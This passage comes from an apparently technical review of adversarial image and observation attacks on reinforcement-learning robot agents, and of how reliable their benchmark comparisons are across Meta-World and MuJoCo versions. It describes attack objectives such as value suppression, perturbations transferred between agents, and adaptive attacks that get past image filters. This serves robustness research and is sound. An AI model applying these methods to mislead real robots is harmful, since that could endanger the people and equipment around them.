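A false image at one step changes $z_t$, which affects the current action and also enters the next step's memory. How long the error lasts depends on how much of it each step passes on. After four steps, about 6% remains if each step passes on half, and about 81% remains if each step passes on 95%. The attack's effect can also last because the wrong action changes the scene. For example, a robot that has fallen over is still on the ground when its memory is accurate again.

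### ARB4WM: four agents and five targets

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on ten Meta-World tasks and ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks. It compared four Dreamer-type agents, which differ mainly in how their encoders learn what to extract from an image.

| Agent | How the encoder learns | Control Suite, clean (out of 1,000) | Meta-World, clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
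| Dreamer | by reconstructing the image from the latent state | 943 | 1.00 |
| R2-Dreamer | by matching the latent state to the encoder's output, with little overlap between features | 929 | 0.98 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | by telling matching pairs of latent state and image from mismatched ones | 903 | 1.00 |
| Dreamer-Pro | by assigning images to learned prototypes | 859 | 0.97 |

The attacker has full access to the agent's networks. For each image, it looks for the change within the budget that maximises one of five quantities:

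- **policy divergence:** the difference between the action probabilities for the true and the false image;
- **policy entropy:** the randomness of the action;
- **value suppression:** the negative of the critic's estimate, so that the estimate becomes as low as possible;
- **latent drift:** the distance between the latent states for the true and the false image;
- **dynamics consistency:** the difference between $z_t$ as computed with the image and as predicted from memory.

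Each attack has a one-step version, FGSM, and a ten-step version that recomputes the gradient before each step of $\epsilon/10$. The ten-step version can change a pixel by the full $\epsilon$ only if every step moves it in the same direction, so it can do little to correct early steps in the wrong direction. Unlike SA-RL, neither version plans over the episode.

Policy divergence and latent drift may be at a disadvantage as objectives because the published search starts from the true image, where both are at their minimum and their gradients should vanish. The MAD attack on state readings had the same problem and needed added noise. Attacks with either objective still did clear damage in the tests, so something must move the search off this point, perhaps the randomness in $z_t$. Latent drift also counts changes in the memory $h_t$, but the agent computes $h_t$ before it receives the current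 image, so the attacker can't change it in that step.

### What the normalised area measures

The main measure in ARB4WM is the normalised area under the curve (nAUC), which combines scores at several budgets into one number. With $R(\epsilon)$ as the agent's score at budget $\epsilon$, it is

$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{(\epsilon_K - \epsilon_0)\,C}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{R(\epsilon_k) + R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}\,(\epsilon_{k+1} - \epsilon_k),$$

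where $C$ is 1,000 for the Control Suite and 1 for Meta-World. An agent with a perfect score at every budget gets 1.

The table gives the results for two of the agents, averaged over the one-step and ten-step versions. The last column shows in how many of the 80 agent-task combinations (four agents on 20 tasks) each objective produced the lowest nAUC.

| Attack | R2-Dreamer, Meta-World | Dreamer-InfoNCE, Meta-World | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | Strongest in |
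|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 | – |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 | 32 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 | 28 |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 | 12 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 | 4 |

Value suppression is surprisingly the most effective attack, given that the critic doesn't choose the actions. It probably works because the policy and the critic read the same latent state. An image that makes the critic's estimate collapse pushes that state towards one the critic associates with failure, and the policy then responds to the wrong situation. The critic-based attack on PPO policies, by contrast, was sometimes weaker than random noise.

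Counting wins exaggerates the differences between objectives, since a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2. For R2-Dreamer on the Control Suite, value suppression and policy divergence are nearly tied. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks on the value estimate, the latent state and the dynamics can be as damaging as attacks on the policy. The results support this well for the value estimate but less well for the latent state and the dynamics, since attacks on those two were strongest in only eight of 80 cases combined.

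R2-Dreamer has the highest average nAUC on both sets of tasks and Dreamer-Pro the lowest. On Meta-World, Dreamer-Pro scores only 0.626 under random noise. The published averages include the random-noise column, which makes the agents look better. Without that column, R2-Dreamer's Meta-World average falls from 0.612 to 0.560. The ranking may also depend on the particular agents trained, because the 20 runs behind each score differ only in their evaluation seeds.

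ARB4WM calls the measure "clean-normalized", but $C$ is the same for every agent. Dreamer-Pro scores 859 on the Control Suite without an attack, so its nAUC can't be expected to exceed about 0.86 even if the attacks do nothing. Under the dynamics-consistency attack, Dreamer scores 0.402 and Dreamer-InfoNCE 0.382. Dividing each by the agent's own clean score gives about 0.426 and 0.423, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in clean performance. Dreamer-Pro remains the weakest after this correction, at 0.350. A fixed scale is useful for measuring how well an agent performs under attack, but it doesn't isolate the performance lost to the attack.

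The area can also be above zero for an agent that fails under every attack, because the curve starts at the clean score. Suppose the budgets are 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. An agent that always succeeds without an attack and never succeeds with one gets 0.17. Different curves can also have the same area. An agent with success rates of 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% at these budgets gets 0.5, and so does one with 100%, 50%, 40% and 20%. At $\epsilon = 0.04$, the first agent always succeeds, while the second fails half the time.

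The agents' higher scores on Meta-World than on the Control Suite don't show that robot arms are harder to attack, because Meta-World scores count successes and Control Suite scores add up rewards.

### Ten tasks that the agents had already solved

The ten Meta-World tasks in ARB4WM are pulling a coffee mug, reaching with and without a wall in the way, opening and closing a window, pressing a button, pressing a handle, and sliding a plate in three directions. *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022) sorts all 50 Meta-World tasks into four levels of difficulty and gives harder tasks more training, from 500,000 steps for easy tasks to three million for very hard ones. Nine of ARB4WM's ten tasks are easy, and the mug task is medium. *One Token Per Frame* (2026) still reports its results by these levels, with 28 easy, 11 medium, 6 hard and 5 very hard tasks.

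Clean scores on the chosen tasks are 0.97 to 1.00, so almost every failure under attack is due to the attack. But the tasks leave out most of the work that needs precision, such as placing an object on a shelf, inserting a peg, or fitting parts together. An arm that must close its gripper around a small object probably has less margin for error than one that pushes a plate, so a smaller attack budget might make it fail.

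Near-perfect clean scores also don't show how close each agent is to failing. Morihira and colleagues trained agents on each of the 50 tasks separately, so harder tasks could have been selected, though the clean scores would have varied more.

### Early frames, late frames and gaps between attacks

Zhang and colleagues attacked only some of the frames in four Control Suite tasks, with budgets up to 0.12. The table gives the nAUC for the two strongest objectives.

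| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer, value suppression | R2-Dreamer, policy entropy | Dreamer-InfoNCE, value suppression | Dreamer-InfoNCE, policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| first half | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| second half | 0.737 | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.791 |
| every second | 0.678 | 0.738 | 0.616 | 0.670 |
| every fourth | 0.890 | 0.936 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
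| every sixth | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.905 |

For value suppression, the rows for the first half and for every second frame are identical for both agents, so one pair is probably a copying error.

Attacks on the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks on the second half. ARB4WM attributes this to the agent's memory, which carries early errors forward. Memory may be part of the cause, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern. An attack on the first half also lowers reward in the second half, while the robot recovers from wherever the attack left it, whereas an attack on the second half ends with the episode.

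False images at every fourth step did little damage, which is evidence against a long-lasting error in memory. If errors persisted for many steps, these attacks would have kept the latent state wrong. Three true images in a row seem to correct most of the error. Running the same test on an agent without a recurrent memory would help to separate the two explanations, as would resetting the memory halfway through the episode while leaving the robot where it is.

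### Cleaning up the images

A simple defence processes each image before the agent receives it, without retraining the agent. ARB4WM tests three such methods on eight tasks: JPEG compression, a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, and added random noise. It measures the share of the loss that a method recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{defended score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{attacked score}}.$$

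Suppose an arm succeeds in 98% of episodes without an attack, 40% under attack, and 70% when a filter cleans the attacked images. The filter recovers 30 of the 58 percentage points lost to the attack, or about 52%. If an attacker adapts to the filter and lowers the defended success rate to 50%, the recovery falls to 17%.

JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most of the agent's score when the attacker ignored them. They remove fine pixel patterns but keep the broad shapes that the agent needs. They also lost the most under an adaptive attack, which here computes the perturbation through the clean-up step and approximates the gradient where the step has none. Random noise lost less only because it had recovered little, and it sometimes lowered the agent's score.

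The benefit also depends on the task. Clean-up helped most when the arm had to slide a plate, probably because the plate and table remain recognisable after smoothing. It helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing blurs the thin pole, whose precise angle the agent needs.

The recovery measure becomes unstable when an attack does little damage. If the clean score is 950, the attacked score 940 and the defended score 900, the recovery is −400%, although the filter lowered the score by only 40 points. An average over small and large attack budgets can therefore depend heavily on cases where there was little to recover.

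Hiding an agent's parameters may not be enough to protect it. On one Control Suite task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, ARB4WM computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the others. The other agents' nAUC was only about 0.24 under perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE and about 0.45 under those from Dreamer. All the agents shared a training set-up, so perturbations computed on a less similar agent might be less effective.

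### Searching for stronger settings

ARB4WM fixes the number of steps and the step size in advance. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for them instead. Its program chooses among five types of attack and sets the budget, the number of steps and several other options for each task. It starts from settings that worked on tasks where the agent's latent states behaved similarly. A language model then proposes new settings, and the program keeps refining those that do the most damage relative to their computing time.

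A better starting point matters because each trial requires running the agent for whole episodes. If a share $p$ of settings is effective, a batch of $b$ trials finds at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^b$. With $p = 5\%$ and eight trials, the chance is 34%. If the earlier results raise $p$ to 20%, the chance is 83%.

The main tests used DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, on 20 Control Suite tasks and 26 Atari games. The table gives the share of the clean return that the attacks removed on some of the Control Suite tasks. The second baseline adapts Claudini, an automated system for finding attacks on language models.

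| Task | Random search | Claudini-style search | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.865 |
| Reacher, hard | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.860 |
| Walker, walk | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.447 |
| Reacher, easy | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.139 |
| Hopper, stand | 0.996 | 0.898 | 0.993 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |

Random search made the ball-catching agent look almost immune, but a stronger attack removed 87% of its return. For the standing hopper, any of the three searches would have led to the right conclusion. The strongest type of attack also varied between sets of tasks. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's decision, was strongest on 14 of the 20 Control Suite tasks but on only two of the 26 Atari games.

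WMAttack's Atari average of 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random search, is less reliable because one game, PrivateEye, contributes a value of 7.146. A value that high is possible because PrivateEye scores can fall below zero. Without that game, the averages are about 0.79 and 0.41, so WMAttack's advantage is still large.

Some of WMAttack's lead may come from larger perturbations. The search chooses the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ itself, and its best Control Suite attacks all used 10 brightness steps out of 255. If the baselines often tried smaller values of $\epsilon$, they would do less damage for that reason alone. WMAttack also took 120 minutes per task on the Control Suite, compared with 59 for random search. Fixing $\epsilon$ and giving each method equal computing time would make the comparison fairer.

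### Reusing a few harmful patterns

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, also attack the critic's estimate but search far fewer directions. They first run the frozen agent without an attack and compute 600 perturbations that lower the estimate. They then extract the 32 pixel patterns that best summarise these perturbations. During the attack, the false image is

$$\hat{o}_t = o_t + V\alpha_t,$$

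where $V$ contains the 32 patterns and $\alpha_t$ their strengths at step $t$. The attacker adjusts only these 32 numbers and blends them with those of the previous frame, so the perturbation changes smoothly over time.

Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3 on the Control Suite's walking task, the Atari game Pong and the survival game Crafter. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 24 steps out of 255, and all began at step 200 of the episode. The table gives the loss of return.

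| Attack | Walker, walk | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD (changes the action most) | 1.8% | 66.7% | 19.8% |
| UAP-RL (same pattern on every frame) | 23.3% | 14.3% | 29.7% |
| PA-AD (learned attacker) | 17.4% | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| Illusory (penalises implausible images) | 16.5% | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| DAPGD (another measure of changed actions) | 18.8% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| CIVA | 26.1% | 85.7% | 29.7% |

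On the walking task, CIVA lowered the return from 952 to 704, only 27 points further than UAP-RL did, with five episodes per attack. The two attacks tied on Crafter, and CIVA's lead was much larger on Pong. However, the Pong scores are all whole numbers and the Crafter scores all end in .10, which is unlikely for averages of five varying episodes, so these results may be less informative than five independent runs.

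The PA-AD row may also understate the attack's strength. Wang and colleagues describe PA-AD as a network that outputs the perturbation directly, as in SA-RL. Such a network has to learn 12,288 pixel changes, which is much harder than learning one target per motor, as the network in the original PA-AD does.

On the walking task, CIVA lowered the return by 26.1%, but a version that attacked the critic's estimate through all pixels, separately for each frame, lowered it by only 12.6%. CIVA limits the attacker to 32 patterns, which can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the search through all pixels must have stopped well short of the best attack. Using 32 random patterns lowered the return by only 6.9%, so the choice of patterns matters. ARB4WM's value suppression also works frame by frame through all pixels, so it may do much less damage than an attack using the same signal could.

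Together, the three studies suggest that a short, fixed list of attacks is a poor test of an agent's robustness. Testing with MAD alone would make the walking agent look almost invulnerable, and testing with UAP-RL alone would miss most of the damage on Pong. On the walking task, WMAttack removed 45% of another DreamerV3 agent's return with less than half of CIVA's pixel budget. CIVA's loss is about a third, even counting only the 800 steps it attacked. WMAttack and CIVA don't include Meta-World, so a natural next test is to run the automatic search on ARB4WM's Meta-World agents at each fixed budget and keep the lowest score. If the search also tries ARB4WM's own settings, the scores can only stay the same or fall, apart from random variation between episodes.

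## Can results from different papers be compared?

Two scores are comparable only if both papers used the same version of the task, the same perturbation budget on the same scale, attacks of similar strength, and the same rule for choosing which policy to report. Few pairs of papers match on all four. Researchers have ranked methods on Meta-World using success rates from two different reward functions. MuJoCo's walking tasks have also changed over the years. Even with identical software, a success rate of 50% over 50 episodes can be off by 14 percentage points by chance.

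### Two reward functions under one name

Yu and colleagues released Meta-World with the V1 rewards. They wrote one reward function for picking up an object and placing it at a goal, then adapted it to other tasks by cutting the parts those tasks didn't need. V2 later replaced V1 in the software, but the benchmark kept its name. McLean and colleagues found that in the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step once the arm has solved the task, while the V2 reward starts at zero and reaches 10.

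Returns would show whether a paper used the V1 or V2 reward, since 100 solved steps give a return of about 120,000 under V1 and 1,000 under V2. But multi-task papers usually report success rates, which don't show which reward was used in training.

To measure the effect, McLean and colleagues trained several multi-task methods with each reward function, using ten random seeds per method and 50 test episodes per task. The table gives success rates in percent for three methods, which differ in how one network shares what it learns between tasks. The "quoted" columns contain the figures from Hendawy and colleagues' 2024 paper, which introduced MOORE.

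| Method | Reward in its own paper | MT10 quoted | MT10 re-run, V1 | MT10 re-run, V2 | MT50 quoted | MT50 re-run, V1 | MT50 re-run, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

When all three methods train on V2, Soft Modularization scores 2 points higher than MOORE on MT10 and 11 points higher than PaCo. The quoted figures instead put MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization and PaCo 14 points ahead, because they compare Soft Modularization's V1 score of 71.8 with V2 scores for the other two. On MT50, MOORE's quoted 12-point lead over Soft Modularization shrinks to a tie when both train on V2. This result is less certain, because McLean and colleagues give MOORE's re-run score as 65.3 in their main comparison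 and 72.0 in an appendix. The higher score would leave MOORE 6 points ahead.

PaCo's fall from 85.4 to 26.2 is the most striking entry, but PaCo's own paper used V2, so the fair comparison is with the V2 re-run's 73.6. That is close to the 71.6 that McLean and colleagues list as the MT10 score from PaCo's own paper. They don't explain why the later paper has 85.4. V1 may also be easier than the 26.2 suggests, because McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its publication, so PaCo ran on V1 with settings chosen for V2.

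Errors like this spread because researchers often run only their own method and copy the older methods' scores from earlier papers. Once a paper has mixed V1 and V2 scores in one table, other researchers can copy the whole table. Re-running the older methods takes a lot of computing time. McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours for MT10 and 25 hours for MT50 on a powerful graphics processor. If those times are for a single run, ten seeds of one method on MT50 take about 250 hours.

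The effect of the reward version depends on the learning algorithm. The multi-task methods build on SAC and train a single critic to predict returns for all the tasks. If some tasks give much larger rewards than others, their errors dominate the critic's training. McLean and colleagues measured a much lower critic error and higher success rates under V2. In meta-learning, the MAML algorithm did about equally well with both rewards, probably because it estimates returns with a simple formula that it refits in each round. RL², which receives the raw reward as an input, did much worse under V1.

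### What the new Meta-World release fixes

The new release lets users choose between V1 and V2 and includes a standard evaluation function, which returns the average success rate, the average return and the success rate on each task. McLean and colleagues urge researchers to state which version they used and to run their own baselines.

Task names in the new Meta-World release end in "v3", as in "reach-v3", but there is no V3 reward. If a paper gives only the name "reach-v3", readers can't tell which reward was used to train its policy.

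The promise of "full reproducibility of past results" in the abstract of *Meta-World+* is too strong. McLean and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published scores of PCGrad, a method that removes conflicts between the updates for different tasks. The PCGrad paper reported 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but their re-run gave 70.5% and 45.8%. They suspect that PCGrad used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. Some older papers also distinguish "fixed" and "conditioned" versions of the benchmark, which the current software doesn't.

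### What this means for attacks on Meta-World

The study didn't attack any policies. The attack studies on Meta-World train one policy per task, so their critics don't have to handle many reward scales at once. The gap between V1 and V2 is therefore probably smaller for them than PaCo's 47 points, but the reward version can still affect their results.

It affects the victim, because on some tasks training on V1 never produced a successful policy to attack.

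Reward scale also affects defences that add a penalty to the training objective, such as SA-Reg. If a solved step gives a reward of 1,200 instead of 10 and the program doesn't rescale rewards, the same penalty weight counts for about 1/120 as much. A researcher who copied the weight from a V2 study into a V1 study would then train an almost undefended policy. Many training programs do rescale rewards, which reduces the problem, but readers can't interpret the weight unless the paper reports the rescaling.

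Learned attackers such as SA-RL depend on the reward too. If the V1 reward makes it hard to learn to open a window directly, it should be at least as hard to learn to open one by misleading a policy that closes windows. The attack would then fail, and the victim would look robust.

Readers can often infer which version a paper used from the size of its returns. The undefended policies of Yamabe and colleagues have clean returns between 3,845 and 4,868, just below the V2 maximum of 5,000 for 500 steps, so they almost certainly trained on V2. Bai and colleagues report returns up to about 2,000, which also fit V2 much better than V1. ARB4WM reports only success rates for Meta-World, so its version can't be inferred this way.

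### Six versions of the walking tasks

The walking tasks have had six versions since 2016, numbered 0 to 5. Version 1 corrected configuration errors, version 2 moved to a newer simulator interface, and version 3 let users change settings such as the reward weights. Version 4 moved to Google DeepMind's simulator interface. Version 5, which the Farama Foundation introduced with Gymnasium 1.0.0, fixed several bugs. Attack studies from 2020 onwards could have used any version from 2 to 5, depending on their date.

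The Foundation publishes guidance on which versions are comparable. Versions 2 and 3 perform identically with the same settings, and their scores can be compared with those from version 4, except on Ant and Humanoid. Versions 4 and 5 differ on most tasks, but HalfCheetah behaves identically in both, which makes it the safest task for comparing old and new papers.

The table lists the changes most likely to matter for an attack. It comes from the Foundation's notes on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper.

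| Feature | Versions 2 and 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, numbers observed by default | 111 | 27 | 105 |
| Ant, penalty for hard contact | yes | off by default | yes |
| Humanoid, numbers observed | 376 | 376 | 348 |
| Humanoid, penalty for hard contact | yes | always zero, through a bug | yes |
| Walker2d, friction of left and right foot | 1.9 and 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.9 | 1.9 and 1.9 |
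| Bonus for staying upright, on the step in which the robot falls | paid | paid | not paid |

Whether Ant's observation includes contact forces probably matters most when comparing results, because the attack budget $\epsilon$ applies to each reading separately. The observation has 111 readings with contact forces and 27 without. If the policy's weights are of similar size, an attacker who can falsify 111 readings can shift the input of a first-layer unit about four times as far as one who can falsify 27. Two papers could therefore both test "Ant" at $\epsilon = 0.15$ against attackers of very different strength.

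**The penalty for hard contact** is small in Ant, where it can't exceed 39 points over 1,000 steps. It is harder to judge in Humanoid, because the Foundation describes the cap in two ways. The formula limits the squared forces to 10 before multiplying them by 0.0000005, which would make the penalty negligible. The list of settings applies the cap of 10 to the penalty itself, so the penalty for one hard impact could exceed the bonus of 5 that the robot receives per step. An attack that makes the humanoid stamp or stumble could therefore lower its return more in version 5 than in version 4.

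Foot friction affects how Walker2d can fall, and it differs between versions. In versions 2 to 4, the right foot slides more easily than the left, so an attacker may find it easier to make that foot slip. In version 5, both feet have the same friction. The Foundation notes that the right foot now needs more force to move, which could also make the walker trip more often, so the net effect on its score under attack is uncertain. Friction sweeps also start from different values. Halving the friction of both feet gives 0.95 for the left and 0.45 for the right in the older versions, but 0.95 for both in version 5.

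Correcting the **upright bonus** has hardly any direct effect on scores. With default settings, the episode ends as soon as the robot falls, so the old rule gave the bonus for only one extra step. This adds 1 point per episode on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 5 on Humanoid. The indirect effect may be larger. The Foundation reports that policies learn faster with the corrected rule, so a victim trained in version 5 may be a better policy than one trained for the same number of steps in an earlier version.

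### The same version number can mean different tasks

A task's version number doesn't always identify the task a paper used. The Foundation notes that Humanoid's body model changed slightly in release 0.21.0 of Gym, but its version numbers, 2 and 3, stayed the same. Results from before that release can't be compared with later ones. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 Humanoid scores predate the change.

Users reported in the GitHub discussion thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that a software fault made the last 84 of Ant's 111 readings always zero when they ran the task with MuJoCo 2.0. Humanoid's contact forces were also zero. When contact forces are zero, the contact penalty in the reward is zero too.

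The simulator fault may have affected some of the attack results for Ant. The weights attached to uninformative readings stay untrained, as with Meta-World's placeholder inputs, and an attacker may still be able to push false numbers through them. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested the 111-reading Ant. If either group used the affected simulator, 84 of the readings that the attacker could falsify carried no information, and part of Ant's extreme vulnerability to learned attacks would come from the fault.

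Users in the thread disagreed about what the fault meant for published research. One argued that comparisons across simulator versions are "pointless", but that methods tested in the same environment remain comparable. Another worried that one method could beat another under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose to it under the older version. The worry seems justified for defences, because a penalty like SA-Reg's pushes the untrained weights towards zero and so would look more useful on the faulty Ant than on a correct one.

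The same version of a task can also have different numbers of readings in different libraries. EnvPool, another library that offers these tasks, lists 27 readings for version 5 of Ant in its documentation, *Mujoco (gym)*, while Gymnasium's version 5 has 105 by default. Gymnasium users can also leave the contact forces out of the readings. A paper should therefore state the number of readings along with the version.

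Results can also depend on which release of MuJoCo was used. The Farama Foundation warns that the simulator's exact behaviour changes slightly between releases because the order of rounding operations changes. A tiny difference can grow when a foot hits the ground, so a single attacked episode may end differently, but an average over many episodes should barely change. A 2026 release made a larger change by redefining two contact settings, margin and gap, which previously determined how close two surfaces had to be before the simulator detected a contact and before it applied a force. The effect on a robot depends on whether its model file uses these settings.

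### Which policy, which attacks and which average

Papers also differ in how they combine many runs into one number. The table compares six studies. Most of its version entries are inferred from the observation length, the paper's date or the size of the returns it reports.

| Study | Likely task version | $\epsilon$ | Attacks | Number printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | walking tasks, version 2 or 3 | 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations | five kinds, lowest average counts | mean of 50 episodes; for DDPG, the policy with the median attacked score of 11 |
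| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | walking tasks, version 2 or 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations | five kinds including SA-RL, hundreds of attackers per policy | mean of 50 episodes for the median of 21 policies |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | walking tasks, version 2 or 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations | earlier attacks plus PA-AD | mean of 50 episodes, apparently one policy per row |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | unclear, since their three tasks have the same observation length in every version | 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations | 2,328 learned attackers per policy | interquartile mean for the best policy of a search, 50 episodes on each of 20 seeds |
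| Bai and colleagues, 2024 | Meta-World, probably V2 | 0.1, apparently in raw units | RAT, SA-RL, PA-AD, noise | success rate over 30 episodes |
| Yamabe and colleagues, 2026 | Meta-World, V2 | 0.3 standard deviations | six kinds, highest attacker's return counts | attacker's return, and success rate over 50 episodes |

Reporting the best policy instead of the median can raise a score by hundreds of points. Suppose a defence's attacked score varies between training runs in a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 400. The median of 21 policies will usually be close to the average, and the best will be about 1.9 standard deviations higher, or roughly 750 points. Two groups could therefore test the same defence with the same attacks and publish scores roughly 750 points apart.

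More effort spent on attacks has the opposite effect. Each extra attacker can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so a defence that faced 2,328 attackers will tend to score lower than one that faced five. The Hopper results show how the two effects can cancel out. In 2020, two versions of SA-Reg scored 1,224 and 1,403 under the strongest attack. In 2026, Andam and colleagues' SA-Reg policy scored 1,129 after far more attacks, but they had also searched for the best policy. These similar scores could easily be a coincidence rather than a successful replication.

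The 2020 study reports medians for DDPG because Zhang and colleagues saw large differences between training runs, which a median can hide. On Walker2d, the median undefended DDPG policy had a clean return of 1,870, while the one trained with SA-Reg and convex relaxation had 4,540. Even under attack, the defended policy scored 1,986, more than the undefended policy scored without an attack. The defence looks hugely successful partly because the undefended policy was poor to begin with. The PPO policy that the same study reports for Walker2d had a clean return of 4,620.

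Comparisons are safest when several papers test attacks on the same trained policies, which is possible with the code and policies that Zhang and colleagues published. The undefended Hopper policy has the same clean return of 3,167 in their 2020 and 2021 papers. The Robust Sarsa attack lowers it to 779 in one and 794 in the other. Results for the critic-based attack differ more, with 1,799 in 2020 and 1,464 in 2021. Returns under that attack vary a lot between episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

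### Chance differences between training runs

Henderson and colleagues examined this problem for clean scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). They trained the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the two averages. Henderson and colleagues also found that different implementations of the same algorithm could give very different results, as could changes to the network's size or the scale of the reward.

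In attack studies, the victim's score depends on its random seed, and a learned attacker such as SA-RL is also trained by reinforcement learning with a random seed. A policy may therefore score well under attack because it is robust or because the attacker had a bad training run. Training several attackers and keeping the strongest addresses the variation from the attacker's seed, but not from the victim's.

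Agarwal and colleagues proposed better statistics for small numbers of runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), and McLean and colleagues followed their advice. One proposal is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. Suppose that eight policies trained with the same defence have these returns under attack:

$$300,\ 400,\ 800,\ 900,\ 1{,}300,\ 1{,}600,\ 2{,}900,\ 3{,}000.$$

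| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Best policy | 3,000 |
| Mean | 1,400 |
| Interquartile mean | 1,150 |
| Median | 1,100 |
| Worst policy | 300 |

The two lucky runs raise the mean but don't affect the interquartile mean or the median. However, the median depends on only the middle one or two runs, so it tends to vary more than the interquartile mean if someone repeats the experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. They compute the interval with the bootstrap, in which a program draws eight runs at random from the eight above, allowing repeats, and computes their interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. When there are several tasks, it draws runs separately within each one and combines the scores after putting them on a common scale.

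The interquartile mean is suitable for judging which training method is usually better. It is less suitable for worst-case claims because it leaves out the worst quarter of the policies. In the example, a quarter of the policies score 400 or less, which cannot be seen from the interquartile mean of 1,150. A robustness study that uses this statistic should therefore also report the lowest score and state whether it dropped training runs or episodes.

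### How much can 50 episodes show?

Suppose that an attack makes a robot arm fail in half of its test episodes. With $n$ independent episodes and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071.$$

A measured success rate of 50% over 50 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%, a margin of 14 percentage points (about 1.96 standard errors) in each direction. Cutting that margin to 5 points would take about 385 episodes.

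This makes some of the comparisons on Meta-World inconclusive. When Yamabe and colleagues tried to make an arm lock a door, their black-box attack succeeded in 50% of episodes, SA-RL in 46% and their no-box attack in 42%. The 95% interval for the difference between 50% and 42% is about 8 points plus or minus 20, so these results can't distinguish the three attacks on that task. Their advantage over the one-step attack, which succeeded in 4%, is far too large to be due to chance.

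The formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack never succeeds in 50 episodes, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The zeros for opening a drawer are good evidence that those attacks rarely work, but they don't prove that the attacks can't work.

The same calculation applies to returns. In 2020, two versions of SA-Reg averaged 2,468 and 2,076 on Walker2d under the combined Robust Sarsa and MAD attack, with standard deviations of 1,205 and 667 over 50 episodes. The gap is 392, and its 95% margin is

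$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1205^2 + 667^2}{50}} \approx 382.$$

The gap between these two policies is barely larger than chance differences between episodes would explain. It is weak evidence of which version of SA-Reg is better, because retraining either one could produce quite a different policy.

To include that variation, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true success rate between training runs. If a researcher trains $k$ policies and tests each for $n$ episodes, the standard error of the overall average is approximately

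$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{nk}}.$$

The table uses $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.15$, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Policies trained | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | ±33 points |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | ±30 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | ±10 points |

More episodes for the same policy barely help, because they don't reduce the $\tau^2/k$ term. Andam and colleagues' 1,000 test episodes per attack give a precise score for one policy under that attack, but they don't show how well another policy trained with the same method would do. With learned attacks, training ten policies also means training new attackers against each one, so this part of the comparison takes the most compute to get right.

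## What do the two benchmarks leave out, and do newer ones fill the gaps?

MuJoCo's walking tasks and Meta-World leave out much of what a working robot has to deal with, including people, soft objects, imperfect sensors and the consequences of accidents. Newer suites add more robots and more kinds of disturbance, but most of their tasks still run on MuJoCo, and adoption has been limited. Robots that learn by imitation are as easy to mislead with false camera images as those trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers have also successfully attacked real robot arms, but these attacks don't show that simulator robustness scores predict how real robots will behave.

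### Six gaps

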